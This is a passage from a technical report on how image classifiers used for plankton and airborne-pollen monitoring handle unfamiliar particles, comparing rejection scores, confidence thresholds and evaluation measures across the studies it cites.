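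DINOv2 should suffer less from this, because its features did not come from a task with only ten classes. But size and broad training don't remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from the largest DINOv2 model, using labelled examples of ImageNet classes and of similar objects outside those classes, and it still could not fully separate the two groups. The plankton classifier used a much smaller DINOv2 model and had no labelled examples of the unknowns.

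### Four ways to score an unfamiliar image

The softmax confidence is only one possible measure of unfamiliarity. Chen and colleagues compared four main types, all arranged so that a higher score means "more likely unknown":

- The maximum softmax score is one minus the confidence score.
- The energy score is −log Σ exp(z(k)), where z(k) is the classifier's output for class k before the softmax function. It takes account of how large the outputs are, which softmax discards.
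- The prototype distance is the distance from the image's features to the nearest class average. The researchers tried three versions of it.
- The Mahalanobis distance is similar but allows for how much the features normally vary. A deviation in a direction in which known images differ widely counts for less than an equal deviation in a direction in which they hardly differ.

To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unknown image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The simplest score did best on all three collections, with an AUROC of 0.916 on ZooScan, 0.883 on IFCB and 0.893 on ZooLake. On ZooScan, this means the known image scored higher in about one pair in twelve.

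That ranking holds for these unknowns. In the Daya Bay experiment of Han and colleagues, the maximum softmax score accepted unfamiliar plankton and bubbles at about the same rate, but other scores accepted them at very different rates. With 95% of the known images kept, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 21% of the bubbles and particles and 45% of the unfamiliar plankton, with the same type of network in both tests. The energy score accepted 57% of the bubbles and particles and 24% of the plankton. Part of that contrast may come from the networks, since the researchers chose the best one for each score and each test, and the energy score used a different network in each test.

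ViM, which combines the features with the classifier's outputs, was the most consistent of the 22 scores tested. When the threshold was set to keep 95% of the known images, ViM accepted 14% of the bubbles and particles and 23% of the unfamiliar plankton. When it was set to keep 99%, these figures rose to 46% and 64%. An operator who needs to keep 99% of known organisms would get little protection against unfamiliar ones, even with ViM.

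Li and colleagues argue that neither confidence scores nor feature distances can be trusted in general. A confidence score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and a feature distance measures how unusual the image's features are. Neither measures whether the image belongs to a known class, so the scores can mislead when a known image is ambiguous or an unknown one has features typical of a known class. Li and colleagues also found that the features that best exposed one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot pick the right features without knowing which unknowns will appear.

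An AUROC of about 0.9 on plankton is good evidence that low confidence and unfamiliarity often go together. Li and colleagues' argument explains why that result doesn't guarantee anything about the next unfamiliar organism. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) criticize the AUROC on more practical grounds, because it doesn't measure whether the accepted images get the right label. It also doesn't show which threshold to use, and a monitoring station has to choose one.

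### Measuring the error in a whole community

Ecologists mostly want to know what share of a community each group makes up. Chen and colleagues therefore defined an error for the whole community, Open-Set Community Distortion, or OSCD. Let p(i) be the true share of group i and p̂(i) the estimated share, with all unknown images forming one extra group. Then

OSCD = ½ Σ |p̂(i) − p(i)|,

where the sum includes the unknown group. The result is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for an estimate that has nothing in common with the truth.

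Two other measures show the direction of the error. OSCD⁺ adds up the overestimates among the known groups, which usually come from absorption, and OSCD⁻ adds up the underestimates, which usually come from rejecting real members of those groups. In a single community, OSCD equals the larger of the two, because the unknown group makes up the difference between them.

Suppose a sample has 500 images, 100 of which show bivalves, a class the classifier wasn't trained on. Assume for simplicity that whenever the classifier doesn't reject an image, it labels known organisms correctly and bivalves as gastropods.

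| Group | True count | No rejection | Strict threshold | Moderate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copepods | 200 | 200 | 100 | 190 |
| Water fleas | 150 | 150 | 100 | 140 |
| Gastropods | 50 | 150 | 30 | 70 |
| Unknown | 100 | 0 | 270 | 100 |
| OSCD⁺ | | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| OSCD⁻ | | 0 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| OSCD | | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

Without a threshold, the gastropod count is three times too high. The strict threshold rejects every bivalve but also rejects 170 organisms from known classes, and the resulting estimate of the community is worse than with no threshold.

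The moderate threshold looks excellent by OSCD, although it wrongly accepts or rejects 60 of the 500 images. It rejects ten organisms from each known group and accepts 30 bivalves. The 30 wrongly rejected organisms replace the 30 missing bivalves in the unknown group, so that group has exactly the right size. The gastropod count is still 40% too high, but gastropods are rare, so this adds little to the total. A low OSCD is therefore more reassuring for someone studying the overall composition than for someone watching a single rare group.

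### Choosing the threshold

To see how thresholds affect such estimates, the researchers assembled simulated communities of 500 images each, drawn at random from the labelled validation and test images. Some communities had equal numbers of every class. In others, one common class made up three quarters of the known organisms, or rare classes were over-represented, or all the unknowns were bubbles and fibres. In most settings they also fixed the share of unknown images at 0, 10, 20 or 40%. This let them vary the composition while keeping the images and the classifier the same. The simulations leave out other changes in a real lake or sea, such as how the known organisms' appearance varies from one season to the next.

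They then chose thresholds in several ways on validation data and applied them to communities made from test images. The table gives the average OSCD for the maximum softmax score.

| Rule for choosing the threshold | ZooScan | IFCB | ZooLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 95% of known images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Detect unknown images best | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
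| Minimise OSCD in simulated communities | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The second rule maximises the F1 score for detecting unknowns, a standard measure that combines precision and recall. On ZooScan it gave an error of 0.498, against 0.119 for the threshold tuned on simulated communities. It kept 43% of the known test images, while the tuned threshold kept 92%. Almost all of the error was OSCD⁻, which came from labelling organisms of known classes as unknown. A monitoring programme that used this threshold would report far fewer known plankton than were present.

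The third rule was the most harmful, although it sounds the most cautious. On ZooLake, the estimate had an error of 0.20 when the classifier rejected nothing, and adding this threshold more than doubled that error.

Part of the damage on ZooScan seems to come from the particular unknowns in the validation data. Rejecting 95% of the unknown images would have meant also rejecting 31% of the known ones, a figure that Chen and colleagues apparently measured on the test images. The threshold they chose on validation images was stricter than the F1 threshold, which already rejected 57% of the known test images. The unknown categories in the validation data must therefore have been harder to tell from the known classes than those in the test data, which made the threshold far too strict.

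By comparison, the first rule did well without using any unknown images. Tuning on communities reduced its error by about an eighth on ZooScan, by 8% on IFCB and hardly at all on ZooLake. On ZooLake, changing the score mattered more. A version of the prototype distance reached an OSCD of 0.09, although the maximum softmax score had the higher AUROC. Choosing between them by AUROC would have meant using the worse score for estimating abundance.

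The right threshold also depends on what the programme reports. On ZooScan, the three most abundant groups identified with either the F1 threshold or the tuned one had an average overlap of 74% with the true top three. Someone who looked only at these groups would not have noticed that the F1 threshold had removed more than half of the known organisms. The problem was easier to see in the number of groups found, which was off by 2.1 on average with the F1 threshold and by 0.5 with the tuned one. When the researchers chose a threshold to give the best value of the Shannon index, a common measure of diversity, the OSCD rose to 0.21.

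### When the tuned threshold carried over

A threshold tuned on simulated communities depends on what those communities contain. Chen and colleagues used ZooScan images to examine this dependence, comparing three errors for each kind of test community. The first is the error of the best rule based on single images. They picked this rule separately for each kind of community, which favours the single-image rules. The second is the error of the threshold tuned on validation communities. The third is the lowest error any threshold could have reached, which can't be known in advance.

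| Test communities | Unknown share | Best single-image rule | Tuned on communities | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes at their usual frequencies | 40% | 0.148 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| One dominant known class | 40% | 0.151 | 0.119 | 0.061 |
| All classes equally common | 40% | 0.191 | 0.174 | 0.094 |
| Rare classes over-represented | 40% | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.181 |
| Unknowns all bubbles and fibres | 10% | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
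| Unknowns all bubbles and fibres | 40% | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.021 |

Tuning the threshold helped in the first three kinds of community once unknowns made up at least 20%, and it helped most at 40%. It helped very little in communities with many rare organisms. In communities with bubbles and fibres, it helped when unknowns made up 10% but did harm at 20% and 40%. The researchers attribute this to the validation communities used for tuning, whose unknown images included no bubbles or fibres.

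Even where tuning worked, it left about twice the lowest possible error in the first two rows. One reason is that a single threshold had to serve communities with very different shares of unknowns. Let u be the share of unknown images, a the fraction of known images that a threshold rejects and b the fraction of unknown images that it accepts. If the two kinds of error affect different groups and the classifier makes no other mistakes, OSCD⁺ is ub and OSCD⁻ is (1 − u)a. A stricter threshold raises a and lowers b, and since OSCD is the larger of the two products, it is smallest where they are equal:

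b/a = (1 − u)/u.

When 10% of images are unknown, the best threshold accepts unknown images at nine times the rate at which it rejects known ones. When 70% are unknown, the ratio is about 0.43, which requires a much stricter threshold. The best threshold therefore depends on the unknown share, q, which also limits what can be known about accuracy in deployment.

The ZooScan data contain almost exactly this contrast. When the researchers drew communities at the frequencies found in each part of the data, unknowns made up 10% of the validation communities and 71% of the test communities, where a single held-out organism dominated. The threshold tuned on the validation communities worked poorly on the test communities. The difference comes from how the researchers assigned categories to the two parts, so it doesn't measure how much plankton communities change at sea. But an organism that is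 absent while people label the images and abundant a few months later would produce the same situation.

A threshold that keeps 95% of the known images would not have been safe in those test communities either. On ZooScan, only 89% of known images have a confidence of at least 0.90, so the threshold would have to be below 0.90, and at least 28% of the unknown images would pass it. If 71% of the images are unknown, at least two fifths of the accepted images belong to no known class. The rule's average error in the simulated communities was low mostly because of the settings where 40% or fewer of the images were unknown.

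### Thresholds tuned on familiar unknowns

Kareinen and colleagues' results on the ZooScan and IFCB collections look more encouraging at first. They tested OpenMax and ArcFace as well as class anchor clustering. OpenMax lowers a class's output for images far from that class's average and moves the difference to an extra "unknown" output. ArcFace trains a network to give images of the same class similar features, compares each new image with a gallery of 100 labelled images per class, and rejects it if none is similar enough. Before any rejection, all three methods labelled more than 96% of the known images correctly. On average, they rejected between 59% and 80% of the unknown images, depending on the method, the collection and how the threshold was set.

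Their best result on zooplankton was an overall accuracy of 93.7%, counting both correct labels and correct rejections. The method correctly labelled 96.1% of the known images and rejected 75.9% of the unknown ones, so unknowns must have made up only about 12% of the test images. With 71% unknowns and the same rates, the overall accuracy would have been about 82%.

Kareinen and colleagues also chose the threshold using validation images that included unknown classes, an advantage an operator would not have. For all five runs, each with different classes held out, they used the single threshold that worked best on average. As they describe the procedure, every class that served as an unknown in the test, except five very small zooplankton classes, had already supplied other images for choosing the threshold. Chen and colleagues used different unknown classes for tuning and testing, which is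 closer to deployment. That probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' conclusions, though they also used different networks and measures.

Bisgin and colleagues measured how much such familiarity can help, using photographs from ImageNet. In one test, the known classes were breeds of hunting dog. They trained a network to give low confidence to a second group of hunting dogs, then tested it on new photographs of that group and, separately, on other four-legged animals it had never seen. They set the threshold so that the network accepted 10% of the foreign images, and counted how many known images it accepted and labelled correctly. This share was 61% when the foreign images showed the familiar dogs and 48% when they showed the unfamiliar animals. A network without the extra training reached 34% and 44%, so the other animals had been easier to reject. The extra training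 helped with both groups, but testing only on the familiar dogs would have overestimated the result for the unfamiliar animals by 13 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether a benchmark should include the choice of threshold. *COSTARR* (2025), a paper on a rejection method, uses a measure called operational open-set accuracy, which sets the threshold on validation data before the test, because an engineer has to predict how a system will perform before installing it. *SmoothOperator* (2026) rejects this measure because it needs a stand-in set of unknowns, often from another collection, and a threshold set on those may have little to do with the boundary between known and unknown classes in the data at hand. It instead reports how many known images a method gets right when the threshold accepts 5% of the test's unknown images as known. This compares methods fairly, but nobody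 can set such a threshold in deployment, where the unknown images have no labels.

For *High throughput in situ imaging reveals widely occurring diel vertical migration*, the researchers used the unclassifiable images from Utö as stand-ins, both to set confidence thresholds and to fill out the test set. Borrowed images are probably better than none, since they come from the same type of instrument, but no one has measured how well the thresholds work on the unfamiliar particles of the Skagerrak.

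A threshold based only on known images needs no stand-ins for unknown ones. Kareinen and colleagues tried a version with a separate threshold for each class, set so that a fixed proportion of that class's own images passes, although they still used unknown images to choose the proportion. On average, this did slightly better than a single threshold on zooplankton and slightly worse on phytoplankton. This method also requires images of every known class. For an unvalidated class, the only ones available are the training images, which the network has learned to recognise with unusual confidence. A threshold set on those would probably be too strict and reject many real members of the class.

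## Swiss pollen counters and the water droplets their reference cannot record

In the plankton studies, a person could look at any image and decide what it showed. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, instead checks its pollen counters mostly by comparing their daily totals with those of an analyst who examines a separate sample of the same air under a microscope. The comparison works for pollen, but the analyst's sample does not record water droplets, which pass through the counters in large numbers during fog and rain.

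### Two ways of counting pollen

The SwissPollen network has automatic counters at 16 sites. Since January 2023 it has published hourly figures for seven kinds of pollen that matter to people with allergies: grass, hazel, alder, birch, oak, beech and ash. *A methodological framework for evaluating real-time bioaerosol classification algorithms* (Meurville, Clot and colleagues, 2026) describes the counters and the classifiers that run on their data.

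The counter, a SwisensPoleno, draws in 40 litres of air a minute. When a particle passes, two cameras at right angles each take a hologram, a greyscale image reconstructed from the pattern the particle makes in a beam of light. A filter discards particles whose size and shape rule out pollen, and a neural network assigns each remaining particle to one of 15 classes. Newer counters also shine light of three wavelengths on the particle and measure its fluorescence, the light it gives off in response. The 2022 classifier, which went into service in January 2023, used only the holograms.

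The reference measurement comes from a Hirst trap, a 1952 design that draws in 10 litres of air a minute and catches particles on sticky tape. In Switzerland an analyst examines 5.1% of the sample, or about 0.7 cubic metres of air a day, so each grain found adds about 1.4 grains per cubic metre to the day's figure. The automatic counter draws in almost 58 cubic metres a day. Meurville and colleagues consider the traps reliable for identifying which pollen is in the air, but much less reliable for measuring how much there is.

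### Grass pollen in the fog

Fog and heavy rain contain droplets between 10 and 100 micrometres across. Grass pollen grains are smooth, round and about 35 micrometres wide, so the two can look alike in a hologram. *Operational pollen classification using digital holography and fluorescence* (Crouzy, Meurville and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hourly grass count at Davos, in the Alps, peaked between 20 and 25 June 2024, and that most of the particles in the peak were water droplets. Late June is grass season, and grass is the main cause of pollen allergy in Switzerland, so someone reading the hourly figures would have had little reason to doubt them.

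An analyst using a Hirst trap beside the counter would have found less grass pollen than the counter reported, which would have shown that the count was too high but not why. In terms of a confusion matrix, the trap estimates how many particles of each pollen class there really were, and the counter gives the number of particles with each label. Neither shows how many particles of one class received the label of another. For droplets, even the true total is missing, so nobody can calculate the share that the classifier recognises.

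### Trained on droplets, but not checked on them in the field

The 2022 classifier had a class for droplets. All the training sets that Meurville and colleagues describe cover the same 15 classes, 14 of pollen and one called "Raindrops". Their list of instruments shows that two counters supplied the droplet images for the holograms-only set, which was used to train the 2022 classifier. The field comparison did not validate the droplet class, so although the classifier often labelled droplets correctly, its recall for them in routine use is unknown.

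An earlier version of the classifier may have had no droplet class. González-Alonso, Oteros and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of meteorological variables and air pollutants on measurements*, examined a 2021 trial of pollen monitors in Munich. They found that the algorithms for several laser-based instruments, including SwisensPolenos, could not tell droplets from pollen in heavy rain, and they report that a raindrop category was added later. If this also applies to the MeteoSwiss algorithm, the new category made it possible to classify droplets correctly, but the class was still unvalidated, so the algorithm's accuracy on droplets remained unknown.

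The developers also held back a fifth of the training material to check the 2022 classifier on images it had not seen. That fifth presumably included droplets, so a recall for droplets may exist, but it would be a poor guide to how well the classifier recognises droplets in Davos fog. According to Crouzy and colleagues, the droplet training data came from the counters' own records during fog or rain, after someone had removed unwanted particles by shape. Droplets that looked like grass pollen could have been removed too, which would leave the ones that are easier to classify.

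An anonymous referee of the paper by Meurville and colleagues objected to such test sets in general, writing that they "cannot be representative of realistic operating conditions" because the data typically come from a laboratory. The droplets came from the field, but selecting them by shape could also make the test unrealistic. The comparison with Hirst traps avoids this selection because it uses everything the counters recorded over several months, but it has no reference for droplets.

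### The supervision rule

Before it had a better classifier, MeteoSwiss tried to suppress false detections with a rule it published in 2022 and calls supervision. The rule accepts a particle only if its score passes the lower of two confidence thresholds and the counter has recorded, in the preceding hours, a set number of other particles with the same label and scores above the higher threshold.

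In the published example, a particle scores 0.68 for birch, 0.25 for alder and 0.07 for hazel. The lower threshold is 0.65, so the particle is a candidate for birch. The program counts it only if at least five other particles have scored 0.98 or more for birch in the previous 48 hours, and otherwise ignores it. In February, when alder flowers and birch does not, there will normally be too few of these high-scoring particles, so the program will ignore what is probably an alder grain.

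MeteoSwiss used stricter settings for the SwisensPoleno in a test at Payerne, in western Switzerland. The lower threshold was 0.75, and the rule required 30 particles above 0.999 within 48 hours. The counter draws in about 115 cubic metres of air in that time. At 10 grains per cubic metre, that air contains more than 1,100 grains, and fewer than 3% of them have to score above 0.999 to meet the rule. The first grains of a season go uncounted, but the rule works without fixed season dates, which would also exclude pollen that arrives unusually early or from far away.

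Suppose that fog leads the classifier to label 200 droplets as grass, with scores between 0.75 and 0.999. In December no grass is flowering, so there are no near-certain grass grains and the program ignores all 200 droplets. In June the counter also records 300 real grass grains, 60 of them near-certain, so the program counts all 500 particles as grass, 67% more than the true number. The near-certain grains show that there is grass in the air, but not that any other particle is grass. Crouzy and colleagues report the same pattern in operation, where supervision had some success outside the season, but staff and automatic checks still had to correct false detections during it.

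Droplets could also meet the condition without any pollen. If 10,000 of them pass through the counter in 48 hours, only 30 (0.3%) need to score above 0.999 for grass. When MeteoSwiss introduced the rule, it warned that where raw false detections are frequent, a failure of supervision can let them through or cut off real peaks.

### Three measures and their blind spots

For the 2026 evaluation, Meurville and colleagues compared daily averages from counters and Hirst traps at five stations during 2024. They computed three measures separately for each kind of pollen over a range of confidence thresholds. In the companion paper, Crouzy and colleagues evaluated the new classifier at the same stations and left supervision off so that it could not mask the classifier's own errors.

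**Kendall's tau** measures whether the two methods put the days in the same order. For every pair of days, one checks whether both methods agree on which day had more pollen. Leaving ties aside,

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs.

A tau of 1 means the same order throughout, and 0 means no overall relation. Even Hirst traps do not reach 1 when compared with each other. Three that stood side by side at Payerne in 2013 had an average tau of 0.64 for grass.

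Tau depends only on the order of the days, not on the size of the counts. A series of 100 days has 4,950 pairs. If fog moves one day from the lowest place to the highest, it reverses 99 of them and tau falls by 0.04, whether the false count is just above the highest real one or 20 times as high. Fog on many days would lower tau noticeably, but so would confusion with another plant. Daily averages also reduce errors that last a few hours, although the public sees hourly figures.

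**The scaling factor** is the number that the counter's concentrations must be multiplied by to match the trap's. Meurville and colleagues choose the factor that minimises the squared differences, then average it over the stations. They accept values up to 24, at which one particle in an hour, or 0.42 grains per cubic metre, scales to about 10, the usual detection limit of a Hirst trap. Crouzy and colleagues treat a lower factor as a sign of better sampling, but false detections can also lower it, as a made-up three-day series shows.

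| | Dry day | Dry day | Foggy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirst trap | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Counter, all droplets recognised | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Counter, some droplets labelled as grass | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| The previous row after scaling | 83 | 42 | 42 |

When the classifier recognises all droplets, the best factor is 5 and the scaled counts match the trap exactly. With the false detections, the best factor is 4.2. The scaled counts are then too low on both dry days and show grass pollen on a day that had none, even though the lower factor looks like an improvement.

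The opposite error, labelling pollen as water, can have no effect on the published concentrations. If a classifier labels half of all real grass grains as water, the scaling factor doubles and the concentrations stay the same. They become wrong only when the share of lost grains changes, for instance because the classifier mistakes more grains for water in damp air.

Droplets have no scaling factor because there is no manual count to match. When too many particles arrive, the counter records only a fraction of them and multiplies its counts to compensate. Meurville and colleagues applied this multiplier to every class except droplets, whose true concentration nobody knows. So if the counter records one particle in ten during dense fog, a droplet mislabelled as grass counts as ten grass grains.

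**The off-season noise ratio** is the average concentration that the counter reports outside a plant's season divided by the average during it. Of the three measures, it is the best suited to finding droplet errors, because it can be calculated without knowing what each particle was. If no grass is flowering, almost anything labelled as grass is an error. The ratio cannot show whether droplets, spores or other pollen caused the error. It also misses false detections during the season, which lower the ratio and so make the counter look better. With averages of 5 outside the season and 50 during it, the ratio is 0.10. If fog droplets add 10 to the average during the season, it falls to 0.08.

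To judge the ratio, Meurville and colleagues calculated two benchmarks from manual birch counts. The unaltered counts gave an average ratio of 0.009. Setting every value outside the season to 35 grains per cubic metre gave 0.165, which they treat as the worst acceptable result. This second benchmark depends heavily on the amount of birch pollen, since a ratio of 0.165 implies an average of roughly 210 grains per cubic metre during the season. Grass in Munich averaged about 69 over its 2021 season, according to figures from González-Alonso and colleagues, so the same 35 grains would have produced a ratio of 0.5. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide for grass, the class that droplets affect most. Meurville and colleagues also advise against comparing the ratio between classes.

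The dates and locations of the field data limit what any of the measures can show. Meurville and colleagues had the whole grass season from only two stations, Buchs and Payerne, and only Buchs also had the winter months before it, because the Payerne series began in May. None of the five series included October, November or December, when fog often covers the Swiss lowlands. All five stations are at low altitude, so the comparison included no mountain site such as Davos.

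### What changed with the 2025 classifier

Meurville and colleagues trained seven new classifiers that use fluorescence as well as holograms and chose one, here called the 2025 classifier, to replace the old classifier. Fluorescence should help especially with droplets, since most are not expected to fluoresce. The table gives the average tau over the stations, with the figure for side-by-side Hirst traps as a benchmark.

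| Pollen | Hirst traps side by side | 2022 classifier | 2025 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Birch | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Hazel | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Grass | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

At the chosen confidence threshold of 0.9, the 2025 classifier had scaling factors of 5.0 for alder, 6.3 for birch and 7.4 for hazel. Its off-season noise ratios were 0.031, 0.076 and 0.11, respectively. All are within the accepted limits, though the noise ratio for hazel is 12 times that of the manual birch counts, which is 0.009.

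The result for alder looks better than it is. The classifier agreed with the traps more closely than the traps at Payerne had agreed with one another, but the Payerne traps ran from 26 March to 26 July 2013. In 2024, the main alder and hazel peaks came before the middle of March. If 2013 was at all similar, the Payerne benchmark of 0.48 comes from the sparse end of the season, when manual counts are least certain.

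For grass, tau may have risen from 0.44 to 0.51 because fewer droplets were included in the count. However, the new classifier also had a different design and more than five times as many training examples, and either change could also have improved its recognition of grass. The gain was much smaller than the differences between stations, where the 2025 classifier's tau ranged from 0.24 to 0.74.

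Running both classifiers on the same particles gives more direct evidence. The 2025 classifier applied the water label to about three times as many particles as the old one did between January and mid-March, and to about three and a half times as many between May and September. These included 12,895 particles that the old classifier had called grass. They made up 18% of everything the new one called water, so they account for only about a quarter of the additional droplets. The old classifier had labelled most of the rest as other pollen, so the droplet problem was probably wider than the false grass peaks suggested.

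That calculation assumes that the new labels are right. The two classifiers disagreed about 12,895 particles, and no reference measurement shows which was correct. The new one is more likely to be right on physical grounds, because it used fluorescence data. It also had to learn more than "no fluorescence means water", because nearly a fifth of its training examples, including pollen, had no fluorescence data. But some of the 12,895 may be real grass pollen grains, and the scaling factor would largely hide their loss.

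Meurville and colleagues partly made up for the missing reference by using data from a counter on the Jungfraujoch, a research station at 3,567 metres that is often inside clouds. Most of what the counter detects there is water, so a large pollen count is probably wrong. Over 13 days in July 2025, the 2022 classifier labelled many droplets as pollen, especially grass pollen, and the 2025 classifier labelled far fewer. This is the paper's best evidence that the new classifier is better at recognising droplets. However, there is too little pollen inside a cloud to show whether the classifier mistakes pollen for water.

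It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to other counters. The first new classifiers were trained on fluorescence data from only a few instruments, and their scaling factors differed widely between stations. Meurville and colleagues suspected that the networks had learned peculiarities of those instruments. They retrained them with data from more counters, and most of the spread disappeared. They could find and repair this fault for alder or birch because each station had a manual count. The droplet images came from four counters, none of them at the five evaluation stations, and droplets have no scaling factor that would show whether the 2025 classifier recognises them poorly on other instruments.

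The network still uses the 2022 classifier for oak because it does better on that class, though Meurville and colleagues could not identify the reason. Some of the classifier's errors with droplets may therefore remain in the oak counts.

Particles other than water are also mistaken for pollen. Between May and September, 57.7% of all particles still received the label of a plant that was out of season. Meurville and colleagues suspect fungal spores, which can pass the shape filter but, unlike droplets, have no class in the classifier.

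### Nine instruments in Munich

The largest comparison of pollen monitors so far had similar gaps. In *Towards European automatic bioaerosol monitoring*, Maya-Manzano, Tummon and colleagues (2023) tested nine kinds of automatic instrument beside four Hirst traps on a roof in Munich from 3 March to 14 July 2021. Independent operators ran the instruments, and the manufacturers received the manual counts only after submitting their own results. Several instruments ran with more than one algorithm, and the researchers assessed each combination of instrument and algorithm as a separate system.

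The manual counts were better than in the Swiss evaluation. Analysts examined 15.8% of each sample, and the researchers averaged the four traps. They also measured the airflow with better meters, found that traps set to 10 litres a minute were drawing between 13.2 and 14.4, and corrected the error. These improvements don't help with droplets, because the manual pollen counts still don't include them.

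Of the four kinds of pollen that the researchers analysed in detail, grass had the weakest agreement. They measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in one series that the other accounts for. For three-hour averages, nine systems exceeded 0.75 for birch, but none did for grass. Maya-Manzano and colleagues suggest several causes, including the variety of grass species, small image collections and confusion with mist or droplets.

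Only the MeteoSwiss algorithm used supervision, which evidently does not catch every false detection outside the season. All three SwisensPolenos running the algorithm reported grass on 31 March and on 8 and 11 April, at least six weeks before the grass season began on 26 May.

For each of these false peaks, Maya-Manzano and colleagues list the pollen that the traps caught that day, such as ash and cypress at the end of March. This is a reasonable way to look for the cause, but it favours pollen as the explanation, because the list includes pollen that was in the air whether or not it caused the peak, and cannot include droplets.

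González-Alonso and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using rainfall and humidity data from a weather station seven kilometres away. They checked whether the ratio of automatic to manual counts changed with either measure. Rain clearly affected two of the simpler instruments and some of the algorithms on one SwisensPoleno. A weather station cannot identify individual droplets, but it shows when they are likely, which the Hirst trap does not. A sensor beside the counter would show this more precisely, since fog can be very local.

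A cruder solution is to discard data from wet weather. For one low-cost particle counter in the trial, the researchers set all values to zero when rain exceeded 2 millimetres an hour or relative humidity exceeded 70%. Humidity was at least 83% for a quarter of the campaign, so this rule erased more than a quarter of the readings, including any real pollen counts. It also removed most of the data that could have shown how the instrument handles droplets.

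The traps cannot record water droplets, but a laboratory test could use a known number of them. *Toward Accurate Real-Time Bioaerosol Monitoring* (Vasilatou, Giannakoudaki and Abt, 2025) presents a general method for testing both the particle detector and the classification algorithm of automatic monitors. Applied to water droplets, such a test would measure the share that a classifier recognises, though the droplets in real fog may have a different range of sizes.

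The dates of the Munich campaign also left several kinds of pollen untested. The alder and hazel seasons were largely over by the time all the instruments were running, and Maya-Manzano and colleagues excluded both from the analysis. Mugwort and ragweed, two important causes of late-summer allergy, shed most of their pollen in central Europe in August and September, after the campaign had ended. One of the systems had been trained on mugwort, so mugwort was another unvalidated class for that system. Unlike the droplets, mugwort pollen could have been tested with the same traps if the trial had run into September.

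Mugwort, ragweed and nettles are all unknown classes for the 2025 Swiss classifier. Crouzy and colleagues advise against using it operationally in a new environment without validating it there, because other pollen, particles or weather could affect it "in unexpected ways".

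## A Swiss pollen classifier on trial in Melbourne

The Swiss 2022 classifier, which sometimes mistook water droplets for grass pollen in Switzerland, also ran for three months in Melbourne. It has no class for the myrtle family (Myrtaceae), which includes eucalypts and bottlebrushes and produces some of the common pollen there. *Evaluating automated pollen monitoring for thunderstorm asthma and public health forecasting* (Lampugnani, Nattala and colleagues, 2026) compared the classifier's counts with those from a hand-counted trap and found close agreement. That agreement is useful for grass pollen, but the total pollen counts could agree even if the classifier assigned eucalypt grains to almost any of its pollen classes.

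On 21 November 2016 a thunderstorm over Melbourne set off an asthma epidemic in which ten people died. Melbourne Pollen's *Ten years on* reports nearly 3,500 excess hospital emergency visits for breathing trouble within 30 hours. The suspected cause is grass pollen that bursts into fragments small enough to reach the lungs. Since 2017 the state of Victoria has issued a daily risk forecast from October to December that combines the weather with the expected grass pollen level. The level is low below 20 grains per cubic metre of air, moderate from 20 to 49, and high from 50 upwards. To be useful for the forecast, a pollen counter has to put each day's grass pollen level in the right category.

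The counter, a SwisensPoleno Mars, stood beside a Hirst-type trap on a university roof from 1 October to 31 December 2022. Trap data are missing for the first few days, which left 88 days to compare. Analysts examined more than 10% of each slide, about twice the share examined in Switzerland, and recorded grass, cypress and total pollen. The total included eucalypt grains, but the study gives no separate figure for them.

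| | All pollen | Grass | Cypress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, sum of daily concentrations | 8,882 | 3,218 | 2,839 |
| Counter's sum compared with the trap's | 25% higher | 16% higher | More than double |
| Trap, daily average | 101 | 37 | 32 |
| Average daily difference between the two | 35.6 | 11.6 | 41.6 |
| R² of daily values | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The two methods put grass pollen in the same category on 72 of the 88 days. On the other 16 they differed by one category, 12 times between low and moderate and four times between moderate and high. The counter classed 96% of the trap's high days as high.

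### Why the totals could agree

Grass and cypress made up 68% of the pollen in the trap, and the classifier has a class for each. Lampugnani and colleagues suggest that this is why R² for total pollen was much higher than in the Munich comparison by Maya-Manzano and colleagues, where the same type of counter reached only 0.55.

A daily total also doesn't depend on which pollen label each grain receives. If the classifier had labelled every grass grain as birch and every eucalypt grain as elm, the unscaled total would have been the same. Mistakes change it only if they remove a pollen grain from the count or add something that isn't pollen.

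If the classifier discards grains, the loss may not show in the reported counts. Lampugnani and colleagues expected the classifier to assign native pollen to its existing classes with low confidence. Mampage, Emmerson and colleagues (2025), in *Hot and dry conditions elevate grass pollen and sub-pollen particle concentrations*, used the same counter in the same season and report a confidence threshold of 99.9%. If Lampugnani and colleagues were right, that threshold would have removed most of the eucalypt grains. But they multiplied the counter's figures by scaling factors, including one for total pollen. Such a factor compensates for losing a constant proportion of grains, as it does when the classifier labels grass pollen as water, but not for losing a proportion that changes. If the classifier rejects all eucalypt grains and the factor suits weeks when they make up 20% of the pollen, the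 scaled total will be only half the true total in a week when they make up 60%.

Sizeable errors are also possible with an R² of 0.92, because it mostly reflects whether the two methods' counts rise and fall together on the days with the most pollen. The average difference between the methods was about a third of the average level for total pollen, and larger than the average level for cypress.

### Yew, cypress and the excess

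The classifier has separate classes for cypress and yew, whose pollen looks very similar. Yews are uncommon in Melbourne, so Lampugnani and colleagues assumed that particles labelled "yew" were really cypress, applied the cypress scaling factor to them and added them to the cypress count. The assumption is reasonable, but the combined count was more than twice the trap's.

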